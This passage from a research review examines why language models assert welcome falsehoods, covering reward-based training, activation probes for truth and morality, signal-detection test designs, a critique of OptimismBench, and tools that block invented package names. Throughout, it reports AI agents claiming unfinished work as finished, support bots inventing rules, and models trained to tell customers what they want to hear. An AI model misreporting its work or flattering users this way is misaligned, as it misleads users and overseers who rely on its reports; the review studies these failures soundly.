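P(x) ∝ P_base(x) × exp(r(x)/β)

The number β controls how far the trained model may move from the base model. Suppose a base model gives a 20% chance to "Yes, the app can export notes" and an 80% chance to "I don't know". If raters prefer the first answer so strongly that its factor is 20 times as large as the second's, the ratio between the two answers becomes 4 to 0.8, and the trained model says "yes" 83% of the time. Llama-3-8b made a jump of about this size when the list didn't mention the feature.

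The formula has the same form as the rule Bear and colleagues found for the numbers that come to people's minds, in which an amount has to be both common and good. For a trained model to give an answer often, the answer has to be both likely under the base model and highly rewarded. Even a large reward won't make an answer frequent if the base model gives it almost no chance.

Whether this amounts to a desirability effect depends on what raters reward. If they reward answers that please the person asking, the model will learn to agree with that person. If they prefer answers that describe the world as it should be, no matter who asks, the model will lean toward such answers even on neutral questions.

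There is little evidence on the second possibility. Post-training increased the drift toward the ideal in the Llama models that Sivaprasad and colleagues tested, though this may be partly because it made the models' answers more typical. OptimismBench's score, which is flawed, moved in opposite directions in the Llama and Qwen models after post-training.

### Which cause fits which error

Training that rewards guessing, along with the pull of familiar patterns, fits errors such as wrong package names and made-up page numbers and birthdays. One wrong name is no more useful to a user than another, so training a model to satisfy users can't explain which name it picks. Guessing also better explains ordinary but unwelcome errors, such as the login rule that Cursor's support system invented. A model trained only to please customers would have been unlikely to tell them about such a rule.

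Training models to give satisfying answers could explain why they go along with a false premise. This explanation fits best when an agent reports unfinished work as finished, because the agent's own records show what it did and it has no need to guess. When a model invents precedents for one side of a lawsuit, there are probably two causes. Training to satisfy would explain the helpful holding, and guessing would explain the case name and volume number.

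The training text most naturally explains why models describe features that a company announced but never built, or official rules that nobody follows. Going by what Shapira and colleagues measured, post-training toward approved behaviour best fits the error in which a model read a faulty proof and described the standard, correct version.

Only the training text and a general preference for approved answers could easily produce a desirability effect in the strict sense, meaning one that appears even when the request and the usual pattern are held fixed. The evidence for both causes is much weaker than the evidence that models guess, or that training can teach them to tell customers what they want to hear.

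## Whether models represent true, likely and good separately

A chatbot might say that the woman's app can export notes because it internally represents welcome statements much like true ones. Or it might represent them differently and still make the welcome statement. The answer would be the same either way, so researchers look for the difference in the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text.

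### Reading and removing a direction

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these activations. For example, they run a model on many true and false statements, record the activations, and train the probe to predict from them alone which statements are true. If the probe also works on new statements, the activations contain something that correlates with truth.

Many probes are essentially a direction, a list with one weight for each number in the activation. Researchers can find a direction by averaging the activations for each of two groups of statements and subtracting one average from the other. To get a reading for a new sentence, they multiply each number in its activation by the matching weight and add up the results.

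Suppose an activation has only two numbers, the morality direction is (1, 0) and the grammar direction is (0.6, 0.8). A well-formed sentence about a kind act has the activation (5, 5), and an equally well-formed one about a cruel act has (−5, 5). Their grammar readings should be equal, but they are 7 for the kind sentence and 1 for the cruel one, because the two directions overlap.

Removing a direction means subtracting the part of the activation that lies along it:

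x′ = x − α(d · x)d

Here x is the activation, d is the direction scaled to length 1, and d · x is the reading. With α = 1, both sentences end up at (0, 5) and get the same grammar reading, 4. Setting α = 2 reverses the moral reading instead of removing it. If a model's answers change after such an edit, the direction affects those answers, which a probe alone can't show.

### Morality, grammar and price

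Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested whether models confuse different kinds of "good". They wrote 17 sentences about acts ranging from donating a kidney to planning an attack, each in four versions with progressively more grammatical errors. People and models rated all 68 sentences for morality and, separately, for grammar. A second set replaced the errors with irrelevant objects of different prices, such as a cheap or an expensive watch on a nurse's wrist.

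People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05. Some models gave lower grammar ratings to sentences about immoral acts. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B, a small model, gave a grammar rating of −3.77 to "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult". The sentence has no errors, and people rated its grammar 8.22.

The table shows how closely some models' ratings followed what they should have followed and how closely they followed morality.

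| Model | Grammar ratings and people's grammar ratings | Grammar ratings and people's moral ratings | Price ratings and real prices | Price ratings and the model's moral ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
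| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.96 | −0.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.00 |

The distortion ran one way, since grammar and price hardly affected the moral ratings. It was also almost absent from the larger commercial models.

Part of the price effect may come from a vague prompt, which asked models to rate the sentence by the "value" of the object in it. When Cho and colleagues explained that they meant the cost of buying the object, whatever its moral associations, the correlation with morality was no longer significant in 14 of the 19 models that had shown it. A similar clarification helped less with grammar, where the effect was no longer significant in 5 of 11 models. When the models were asked to reason step by step, the grammar effect was no longer significant in any of the 11.

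Cho and colleagues then edited the activations of three of the smaller models. Weakening the morality direction brought both grammar and price ratings closer to the correct answers. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer, still below the 0.78 the model reached when it rated the objects on their own.

Cho and colleagues' charts show the results for α = 2. In the two-number example, that setting would only make the cruel sentence look more grammatical than the kind one. They report that plain removal, which is easier to interpret, also helped. Both results show that moral information was interfering with the other judgments.

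The researchers also checked whether the models were reacting to unusual text or unpleasant scenes rather than to morality. In Qwen2.5 7B, morality and grammar ratings still correlated at 0.49 after adjusting for the probability the model assigned to each sentence. Morally neutral scenes, from a hot bath to a decomposing rat, affected grammar ratings less than moral scenes did. The average correlation was 0.18 for neutral scenes and 0.37 for moral ones.

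That last result matters for invented features because an export button is pleasant to have but not morally good. An effect of pleasantness would be closer to a desirability effect than an effect of morality would, and here it was weak. More importantly, none of these tests had models judge whether a sentence was true. A model could rate a cruel sentence as less grammatical and still judge correctly whether the cruel act took place.

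### What "must" does to a judgment

Models also need to recognise when a sentence is about what should be. In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to" to everyday sentences such as "I play with the boy's cars" and asked models whether the result expressed an obligation. The share of sentences that GPT-4o judged to be obligations rose from 2% to 98%. The abstract reports over 90% for language models in general, but in the main comparison only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini exceeded 90%. The other four models ranged from 54% to 89%.

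In a survey of 100 people, adding "must" to everyday sentences raised the average obligation rating from 1.90 to 3.33 out of 5. GPT-4o's rating rose from 0.10 to 4.90.

However, many of the models' answers are defensible. "I must play with the boy's cars" does express an obligation, even if nobody is obliged to play with them. When Park and colleagues gave models four worked examples and asked them to reason, the average share fell from 88% to 28%, so the models could apply a stricter meaning once they had seen it. The added words also made little difference in 110 scenarios where something prevented a person from keeping a commitment. In one, a roommate had promised to clean but woke up with a migraine.

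Park and colleagues also used sentences that imply a duty through someone's role, without a word like "must", such as one about a dog walker who makes sure that dogs get outside. GPT-4o identified an obligation in only 6% of them, while people gave them an average of 3.11 out of 5. A model that relies this heavily on the word "must" may treat a rule in the present tense, such as "Nurses check every patient's wristband", as a report of what happens. But models differ widely, and Llama-3.1-8B identified an obligation in 98% of the same sentences. A sentence about a dog walker may also just report what she does.

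### What truth probes pick up

In *The Geometry of Truth*, an early study of truth directions, Marks and Tegmark (2023) asked whether their probes followed truth or only something correlated with it. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares their results with those of a classifier that sees only the wording of each statement. Probes trained on number comparisons judged Spanish–English translations with 97% accuracy, while the wording classifier got 49%, about chance. Number comparisons and translations have little in common except that they can be true or false, so this is good evidence that the probes had found something close to truth.

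The training set for that test included both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. A probe trained only on "larger than" statements had an accuracy on "smaller than" statements of 55% in a model with 70 billion parameters and 7%, far worse than guessing, in one with 13 billion. The probe had probably learned to detect whether the first number was bigger, which makes a "larger than" statement true and a "smaller than" statement false.

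A probe meant to detect truth could instead detect whether a statement is good news. If most of the false statements in its training set were alarming and most of the true ones were reassuring or neutral, it could score well by detecting alarming content. Negation causes a similar problem. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) describes earlier work in which probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones.

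Familiarity is harder to separate from truth, since people repeat true statements more often than most false ones. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) acknowledges that truth probes probably capture the overlap between facts and widely accepted beliefs. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem with an artificial language in which each subject has one correct attribute and some passages are consistently false. A model trained on this language learned to represent truth because the truth or falsity of the first statement in a passage helped it predict the next one. A model might learn to distinguish plans from reports for the same reason.

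Models can also represent what people believe separately from what is true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trains one probe to detect truth and another to distinguish falsehoods that people of a past era believed from ones they didn't. The directions the two probes learn are almost at right angles, so one probe's reading does little to predict the other's. The paper warns that its truth probe may be detecting coherence or likelihood instead of truth.

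Truth probes may be least useful for agents that overclaim. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds that truth directions are reliable mainly for facts that a model can recall, and become unreliable when it has to work out intermediate results. An agent can't recall whether it has read all 240 proofs in a folder, so it has to go through its record and count.

Even an accurate truth probe doesn't show that the model uses the information when it answers. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) describes a direct test, in which researchers remove a candidate truth direction and check whether the model stops answering "Yes" to "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris." Researchers also disagree about how often a model's activations contain a right answer that the model doesn't give. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites research in which this happened, but another recent paper is titled *Do Hidden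 States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not* (2026).

### Signals that a name is familiar

When a model answers a question about an obscure app, its answer may depend more on whether the app seems familiar than on whether any particular statement seems true. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) looked for a familiarity signal with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Some features were active almost only for familiar names, and others almost only for unfamiliar ones. When the researchers strengthened a feature for familiar names during a question about a made-up athlete, the model became more likely to invent an answer.

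This is a possible mechanism for the plain guessing account. A small app with a name like "Simple Notes" might activate a "known" feature because the words are so common, and the model would then answer as if it had information about the app. It would be as likely to invent a deletion rule as an export button, because the feature responds to the app's name regardless of whether the invented detail is good or bad for the user.

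*HalluSAE* (2026) links some features to wrong numbers and others to errors that substitute one person or thing for another. These categories don't separate welcome falsehoods from unwelcome ones. An easy way to look for features linked to welcome falsehoods would be to sort the same errors by whether each false claim was good news.

### Crossing true with good

No published study seems to have varied truth and desirability independently while reading a model's activations. The experiment would need four groups of statements, which could all be about the features of real apps:

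| | Welcome | Unwelcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True | An app that exports notes is said to export them | An app that deletes old notes is said to delete them |
| False | An app that can't export notes is said to export them | An app that keeps all notes is said to delete old ones |

The researchers would choose welcome and unwelcome features that are equally common in apps of this kind, and wordings to which the model assigns equal probability. They would train a truth probe on neutral facts, such as capital cities, and compare its average readings for welcome and unwelcome falsehoods. If the model represents true and good separately, the averages should be the same. If it mixes them, welcome falsehoods should get higher truth readings, and removing a desirability direction should close the gap.

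*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) tested whether models represent grammar separately from plausibility. Probes trained on plausible sentences were on average only about one percentage point less accurate on implausible ones, so they were mostly detecting grammar.

If researchers found the desirability direction by comparing welcome statements with neutral ones, it might pick up any emotional content. This problem can be large. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) compared six unrelated, non-moral concepts with the same neutral sentences and found that their directions looked more alike than directions for six kinds of moral concern. Comparing welcome statements with unwelcome ones would be safer. As with Cursor's login rule, researchers would first have to decide whom a statement must be good for.

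The researchers should also ask the model how likely each statement is. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) found that a single inferred degree of belief predicted much of what capable models said and decided across 16 prompts, and that the probabilities these models stated were fairly good measures of it. If the probe's results and the stated probabilities differed on falsehoods that would be welcome if true, the probe might be measuring something other than belief.

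Running the experiment both with and without step-by-step reasoning would be useful, because reasoning removed most of the grammar effect in Cho and colleagues' study. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 18 models' survey answers with people's and finds a related bias, a moderate preference for benevolent answers, which reasoning also reduced. A model might therefore mix true with good when it answers quickly but separate them when it reasons first.

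The result would also show what kind of remedy to look for. A model that represents welcome falsehoods as true needs better information or a correction to its representations. If a model asserts welcome falsehoods more often than unwelcome ones, but its truth readings are the same for both, the problem lies in how it selects what to say. This was mostly the case after Liang and colleagues trained their shop assistants to satisfy customers.

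## How to test for a pull toward the desirable

Suppose a researcher collects 100 features that chatbots have falsely attributed to note-taking apps, and users would welcome 80 of them. That count alone doesn't show a pull toward the desirable. If users would welcome 80% of the features a small app might plausibly have, guessing among those features would produce about the same count. The researcher also needs to know which plausible features the chatbots didn't invent, and how readily they acknowledge features that exist.

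Psychologists who study human optimism have had a similar problem. In a standard test, people rate their own risk of an event such as lung cancer from −3 (much less likely than the average person) to +3, and a group average below zero counts as optimism. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, point out that even people who knew their own future would look optimistic on this test. About 6% of people in the UK get lung cancer. If those 6% answer +3 and everyone else answers −1, the average is 0.06 × 3 − 0.94 × 1 = −0.76.

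The same arithmetic makes people look pessimistic about rare good events, because most people won't experience those either. But researchers have mostly asked about rare bad events and common good ones, the combination most likely to make people look optimistic. When Harris and colleagues controlled for these problems in five studies, they found no remaining optimism.

### The crossed design

A better test uses the four groups from the proposed experiment with truth probes: welcome and unwelcome features that an app has, and welcome and unwelcome features that it lacks. The researcher asks about every feature in the same neutral words and records how often the model answers that the app has it.

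The welcome and unwelcome items have to match in other respects. If 60% of similar apps have an export button, the researcher could pair it with a storage limit that 60% of them also have, so that both features are equally common. To balance what users want to hear, half the questions could come from users who hope for a "yes" and half from users who hope for a "no", like the journalist with the hostile review.

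Familiarity is harder to match because companies advertise export buttons but put deletion rules in the small print. The probability a base model assigns to a description of each feature roughly measures how familiar the feature is. People who haven't seen the model's answers should rate how desirable each feature is.

Neutral items would also help, because without them a researcher can't tell whether a model is too ready to assert good news or too reluctant to assert bad news. *Warmth and competence predict overoptimistic beliefs for out-group but not in-group members* recommends including neutral items in studies of people.

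### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A model answers questions about 400 features, 100 in each group, and asserts that the app has the feature this often:

| | Feature exists | Feature doesn't exist | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Welcome | 95% | 30% | 2.17 | −0.56 |
| Unwelcome | 85% | 10% | 2.32 | +0.12 |

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say "yes". It assumes that each item gives the judge some amount of evidence, and that the judge says "yes" whenever the evidence passes a threshold. The amount of evidence follows one bell curve for real features and another for absent ones. Real features give more evidence on average, but the two curves overlap.

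Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. A negative criterion means that the judge says "yes" readily. If H is the share of real features that the model asserts and F is the share of absent ones, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

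where z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. For the welcome features, z(0.95) is 1.645 and z(0.30) is −0.524, so d′ is 2.17 and c is −0.56.

In this example, the model tells real features from absent ones about equally well whether or not they are welcome, but it asserts welcome ones on less evidence. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) points out that a model can hallucinate either because it lacks knowledge or because its threshold for asserting something is too low. More information about apps would help with the first problem but might not help with the second.

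Accuracy alone would be misleading. Here the model is right about 82.5% of the welcome features and 87.5% of the unwelcome ones, so it seems worse at telling which welcome features exist. If 80% of the features on each list existed, the same model would be right about 90% of the welcome ones and 86% of the unwelcome ones, which would reverse the conclusion. *Signal detection theory with multilevel models for dyadic judgments* (Samara, 2026) warns of this problem in studies of whether people can tell that a date is interested in them.

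A regression can estimate the same quantities from individual answers:

P(yes) = Φ(b₀ + b₁R + b₂D + b₃RD)

R is 1 if the feature exists and 0 if not, D is 1 if it is welcome and 0 if not, and Φ converts a position on the bell curve into a probability. The table gives b₀ = −1.28, b₁ = 2.32, b₂ = 0.76 and b₃ = −0.15. The sensitivity for unwelcome features is b₁, and b₃ is the change in sensitivity for welcome ones. The change in criterion is −b₂ − b₃/2, or about −0.68.

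With real data, a researcher would add terms for familiarity, regularity and the user's hopes, in case the matching was imperfect. Samara also recommends letting the baseline vary between judges and between the things they judge, which here are models and features.

With 100 independent items per group, the standard error would be about 0.34 for the difference in sensitivity and 0.17 for the difference in criterion. The difference in sensitivity could easily be due to chance, but the difference in criterion is four times its standard error.

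### What a lower criterion can mean

A lower criterion for welcome claims can be sensible. A judge who wants to be right as often as possible should say "yes" more readily to things that usually exist. If both bell curves have the same width, the best criterion is

c = −ln(π / (1 − π)) / d′

where π is the share of items that exist. Both of the model's criteria would be ideal if 77% of the welcome features and 43% of the unwelcome ones existed. In the example, half of each exist. But a model that had learned about apps in which welcome features are more common might bring that expectation to the test, which is why the two lists must match in regularity.

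Post-training may make this problem worse. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether texts were written by people or by AI, and varied the base rate stated in the prompt. The base models adjusted their answers less than the stated rate justified, while most of the post-trained models adjusted theirs more. If models also overreact to patterns they learned in training, a small mismatch in how regular those patterns are could look like a large desirability effect.

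The criterion also doesn't show where in the model the effect arises. *Sensory and decision-making processes underlying perceptual adaptation* explains that when people's judgments shift, either their threshold or the evidence itself may have changed, and that behaviour alone can't distinguish the two. With a language model, a truth probe could help tell them apart.

The formulas assume that the two curves are equally wide, but for language models they often aren't. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three small models on factual questions. Equal widths would give a slope of 1 when z(H) is plotted against z(F), but the slopes were between about 0.5 and 0.9. The two rows of the invented table lie on a line with a slope of 0.80. If that were the model's true slope, a shift in the criterion would explain the whole difference between welcome and unwelcome features, and the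 small gap in sensitivity would be an artefact of assuming equal widths. A researcher could estimate the slope by measuring the model's confidence as well as recording its yes-or-no answers.

Cacioli also found that changing the temperature, a setting for how randomly a model chooses its words, affected both sensitivity and criterion, so researchers should keep it fixed. Very good models may assert every real feature or no absent ones, which makes z infinite. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), which applies these measures to models' refusals, avoids this with a standard correction that in effect adds half a "yes" and half a "no" to each group.

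Some models favour "yes" or "no" whatever the question. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) examines more than 37,975 variations of questions, and *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) summarises the result as a bias toward "no" in English. In the latter's own tests, the direction depends on the model. In the crossed design, a general preference for "yes" moves the criterion by the same amount for welcome and unwelcome features, so it doesn't affect the difference between them.

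### Why OptimismBench doesn't measure optimism

OptimismBench lacks this protection. Some algebra shows what the score that Cho and Koshiyama use, P(success) + P(failure) − 100, actually measures.

Suppose a model's unbiased estimate of success is p, it adds n points to whichever outcome the question names, and optimism adds o points to good outcomes and subtracts o from bad ones. Then

P(success) = p + n + o

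P(failure) = (100 − p) + n − o

and the score is 2n. Optimism raises one answer and lowers the other by the same amount, so it cancels out. The score measures only the tendency to rate whatever the question asks about as likely.

Cho and Koshiyama write that their design separates optimism from a general tendency to agree, but they don't explain how. They do concede that GPT-5.4-mini's positive score comes from "joint inflation" of both estimates rather than from optimism. Their averages for six models, from a smaller set of runs, suggest that the problem isn't limited to that model:

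| Model | Chance of success | Chance of failure | Success minus failure | OptimismBench score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +1.5 | +13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | −1.3 | +9.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | −6.6 | +6.1 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +2.6 | +5.0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | −7.5 | +3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −5.5 | −7.7 |

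Three of the five models with positive scores rated failure as more likely than success. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1, the gap was larger than for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only one of the six models that the benchmark labels pessimistic. The paper defines classical optimism as an average above 50 for success and below 50 for failure, and none of these models meets that definition.

This doesn't show that Gemini Pro 3.1's predictions are too pessimistic. The scenarios are short invented stories without known outcomes, and failure may have been more likely than success in many of them.

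The paper's labels can be odd. In one of its examples, GPT-5.4 gave a student a 72% chance of passing an exam and a 20% chance of not passing. The paper calls this response pessimistic because the two numbers add up to only 92%.

The models scored perfectly when a scenario stated the odds, but this doesn't validate the measure. If a scenario states that 25% of applicants get in, a model can answer 25 and 75, which add up to 100. This shows that the models can use a stated number and subtract it from 100, but not what distorts their estimates when no number is given.

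The comparisons of base models with their post-trained versions need the same reinterpretation. The largest change was in Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, whose score went from −17.5 to +36.0, so its estimates of success and failure added up to about 82 before post-training and 136 afterwards. On average, the model rated the named outcome as much more likely after post-training, but it could have become more optimistic, less optimistic or neither.

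Cho and Koshiyama also applied their formula to two rating tasks. Models rated how significant opportunities and risks were in the first, and how strongly they would recommend acting or not acting in the second. All seven models looked optimistic on the first task, and six looked cautious on the second. But the models may just have rated both opportunities and risks as significant and recommended neither course strongly.

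### Data that would identify optimism

Data on actual outcomes would solve the problem. Averaging P(success) and 100 − P(failure) removes the effect of naming an outcome and leaves p + o. If a researcher knew that 55% of students like the one in the scenario pass, an average estimate of 65% would be 10 points too favourable. That error could still come from a gap in the model's knowledge of exams, so the researcher would also need to test bad outcomes that are equally common.

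Another approach doesn't require the true odds. The researcher could ask for the chance of rain on Saturday in two stories that differ only in whether the main character has bet on rain or against it. The question names rain both times, so

P(rain, if welcome) − P(rain, if unwelcome) = (p + n + o) − (p + n − o) = 2o

The stories mustn't contain other clues about the weather. A farmer whose crops are dying would welcome rain, but dying crops also suggest a drought.

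*Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation* (Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot, 2019) used a similar reversal with people. In the experiment, 84 participants watched telephones and televisions pass on a conveyor belt and judged whether they were in a telephone factory or a television factory. Each factory sometimes made the other product. Participants had "invested" in one kind of factory and got a bonus whenever they were in it, whatever they answered, so wishful answers earned them nothing extra. They misjudged 31% of the factories they hadn't invested in, but only 25% of the ones they had.

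Gesiarz and colleagues inferred that people both started slightly closer to the welcome conclusion and gave welcome evidence more weight. More evidence can correct a biased starting point but may not correct a bias in how people weigh evidence. Researchers could test language models with the same game, using a story in which one factory, chosen at random, would bring jobs to a town and the other would pollute its river.

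It also matters whether people believe something because they want it to be true or because they already thought it likely. In *The Heart Trumps the Head*, Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017) separated the two by asking 900 people which candidate they wanted to win the 2016 US presidential election and which they expected to. People changed their beliefs more when new evidence favoured the candidate they wanted, whether or not it fitted what they expected.

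By contrast, studies that vary both whether a statement is true and whether it suits people's politics do not separate these explanations. In *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach*, people were much more willing to believe statements that suited their politics (an effect size of about 0.66), but only slightly better at telling which of those statements were true (about 0.08). *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* reports a similar pattern for news headlines. This pattern resembles the invented example, but people may also find statements that suit their politics more plausible or have heard them more often.

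### Recent tests of language models

Two studies from 2026 at least partly separate desirability from probability in language models, and neither finds optimism. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) gave models matched pairs of new evidence, one showing that a patient was getting better and the other that the patient was getting worse. Bad news moved their risk estimates more than good news did, by 4.8 percentage points for subtle evidence and 19.7 for strong evidence. Part of the gap could arise because a low risk has more room to rise than to fall. But after an adjustment for this, strong bad news still had the larger effect in 67% of cases and strong good news in 27%.

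This is evidence against a general pull toward good news, though medicine may be a special case because caution is normal there. The models were also asked to estimate a risk, which names the bad outcome. A tendency to move toward whichever outcome is named could produce the same result, and also asking for the chance of recovery would help rule that out.

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that models interpret both positive phrases such as "likely" and negative ones such as "unlikely" as meaning higher probabilities than people do, whether the event is good or bad. If the test had included only good events, this would have looked like optimism.

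One of Cho and Koshiyama's results seems to point the other way. Adding one encouraging sentence to a scenario raised estimates by 13 to 15 points, while adding one discouraging sentence lowered them by only 7 to 10. But they didn't match the sentences for strength, and "The founder has 10 years of industry experience" may be stronger evidence than "The founder has no prior startup experience".

The crossed design already works on language models, with believability in place of desirability. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested whether models could judge an argument's logic when that logic conflicted with the believability of its conclusion. Twelve of 14 models did worse when the two conflicted. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy fell from 82% to 35%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell only from 100% to 99%. A version with welcome and unwelcome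 conclusions, matched for believability, would test for a desirability effect in reasoning. The large differences between models are a reason to include the newest ones.

### Grades, evidence and records

Reversing the grades, as in the glubbing experiment, gives the clearest evidence of cause, because only the grades and the story behind them change. But researchers can do this only when they can choose what counts as good. They can't do it with an export button, for example, which is useful regardless of the prompt. The method can therefore show that a pull exists, but not how many everyday errors it causes.

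Varying what the model is told, as in the shopping experiment, shows whether its claims depend on evidence. Every customer in that experiment wanted the feature, but a further test could include customers who want to avoid a feature, such as a microphone in a television. A model that tells customers what they want to hear would deny that the television has a microphone, while one that claims features by habit would still say it has one.

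Checking an agent's report against its records can show that the report is false and that the agent had the facts. This also works in ordinary use, where nobody can assign outcomes at random. But it doesn't show why the agent made the error, because a finished job usually fits all three senses of "should".

A security test could separate a tendency to favour good news from a tendency to claim that a task was completed. Suppose a company asks an agent to try to break into its test server, and hopes the server will hold. Researchers arrange for half the attempts to succeed and compare the agent's reports with the server's records. An agent that tends to claim it completed the task will report break-ins that never happened, while one that favours good news will report that the server held when it didn't.

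## How to keep what is plausible apart from what is known

The woman who wants to export her notes needs to know whether the app has an export button, or at least that the chatbot's answer is a guess. Developers and users can help by changing the question, limiting what the model can write, checking the answer, training the model differently, or labelling where each statement came from.

### Changing the question

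A user could ask whether an app has an export button and, separately, whether one would be useful, so that the model can say a button would make sense without claiming that it exists. No study seems to have measured whether asking both questions reduces false claims. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) came close in *LLM Ghostbusters*, where they asked models which packages a program required and, separately, which would be useful for the task. However, they published only a combined rate of invented names, so readers can't tell whether the second question produced more of them.

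A user can also supply a base rate, such as "60% of small note-taking apps can export notes". The models in OptimismBench used stated odds correctly when asked for a probability, but they may ignore the odds when asked for a single answer. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, then asked it 200 times. It answered A every time, though it correctly gave 70% and 30% when asked to describe the distribution.

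Jang and colleagues found the same gap with 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, each with five possible answers. Researchers who use models in place of survey respondents usually have the model play many different people and count its answers. The study compared this method with asking the model once for the share of people who would choose each answer. It measured error as the share of answers that would have to move to another option to match the real survey. The error was 46% when the model played 100 people and 22% when it estimated the shares directly. On the 25 questions where the direct estimates were worst, their error was 34%, still lower than the 49% from role-playing.

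Asking a yes-or-no question about an obscure app is like asking for one sample. If a model has learned that 80% of such apps can export notes, it may say "yes" every time, and the user can't tell that the other 20% can't. Asking "What share of apps like this can export notes?" would reveal that "yes" was a guess. Similarly, GPT-4 gave an accurate average for the glubbing hours even though its samples were skewed toward the healthy end.

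Jang and colleagues didn't test factual questions about a single thing, and most of their results come from GPT-4o, now an old model. A description can't be better than what the model has learned. If a model has read mostly announcements by app makers, it will also overestimate the share of apps with an export feature.

Warning the model seems to do little. On Jang and colleagues' five sampling tasks, the average error was 0.52 both with a plain request and with a prompt that named the bias. Six other changes, including worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, lowered it only to between 0.43 and 0.50, while asking for a description lowered it to 0.03. In the glubbing experiment, telling GPT-4 not to choose numbers that were too low didn't remove the drift either. Nobody seems to have tested a warning against confusing what should be true with what is true in ordinary factual answers.

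Prompts may work better when they give the model something to say other than a plausible guess. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, a sentence that did this made agents report failed tools far more honestly.

### Limiting what the model can write

*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that makes it impossible for a model to write a nonexistent package name after "pip install", the command that installs Python packages.

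PackMonitor first turns the 706,618 names on PyPI into a map of letters. Each point on the map represents the letters written so far and leads only to letters that continue at least one real name. The map also marks where a name is complete. While the model writes, PackMonitor checks for installation commands in code blocks and leaves all other text unchanged.

When the command appears, PackMonitor starts following the map. The model still assigns a probability to every word fragment that could come next, but PackMonitor checks each fragment letter by letter and sets its probability to zero if the letters lead off the map. The model then picks from the remaining fragments, and it can end the name only where a real name is complete.

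For example, models sometimes recommend installing "google-protobuf", probably because Python programs import that library as "google.protobuf". The package is called "protobuf", so PackMonitor would block the last part of the wrong name.

Liu, Liu and colleagues tried this on five small models that had invented between 3% and 8% of the packages they recommended. With PackMonitor, the rate was zero for all five, as it had to be, because the same list limits the names and determines which ones count as invented. Answers took 7% to 28% longer, an increase of at most about 0.6 seconds. The models' scores on a standard coding test didn't change, but that test asks for functions rather than installation commands, so PackMonitor would have had few package names to restrict.

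These results don't show whether the model picks the right package. Once it has written "google-", it has to finish with a real name that begins that way, and that package may do something else. If no package exists for the job, the model still has to name one. An invented name at least produces an error when someone tries to install it, whereas the wrong real package may install without one.

The method needs a closed list, which is a complete set of valid answers in a fixed form. Such lists exist for package names and for the numbered articles of a civil code. The maker of the note-taking app could list every menu and button and restrict its support chatbot to those names, which would stop it from inventing "Export all notes". But no list contains every true sentence about the app, so the chatbot could still promise, in ordinary words, that the app never deletes notes.

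### Looking up names after the model has written them

A program can also let the model write freely and check the names afterwards. Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026) did this for six models in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*. They found no invented imports in 1,134 pieces of code for routine tasks, after allowing for common packages whose import and install names differ. These tasks mostly called for well-known libraries, which left the models little to invent. Of 600 pieces of code written for requests that named an obscure or made-up library, such as "Use the deeplog package for log anomaly detection", 244 contained an invented import. When the library didn't exist, the models often accepted the false premise that it did.

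Detecting a false package name is easier than getting the model to correct it. Raj and Sahu had a small model try again whenever their detector flagged a package, then passed the remaining failures to a larger model from the same family. On 300 prompts, about a third of them designed to provoke false names, the share of answers without a flagged name rose from 62% on the first try to 76% at the end. The larger model failed on about 84% of the tasks it received.

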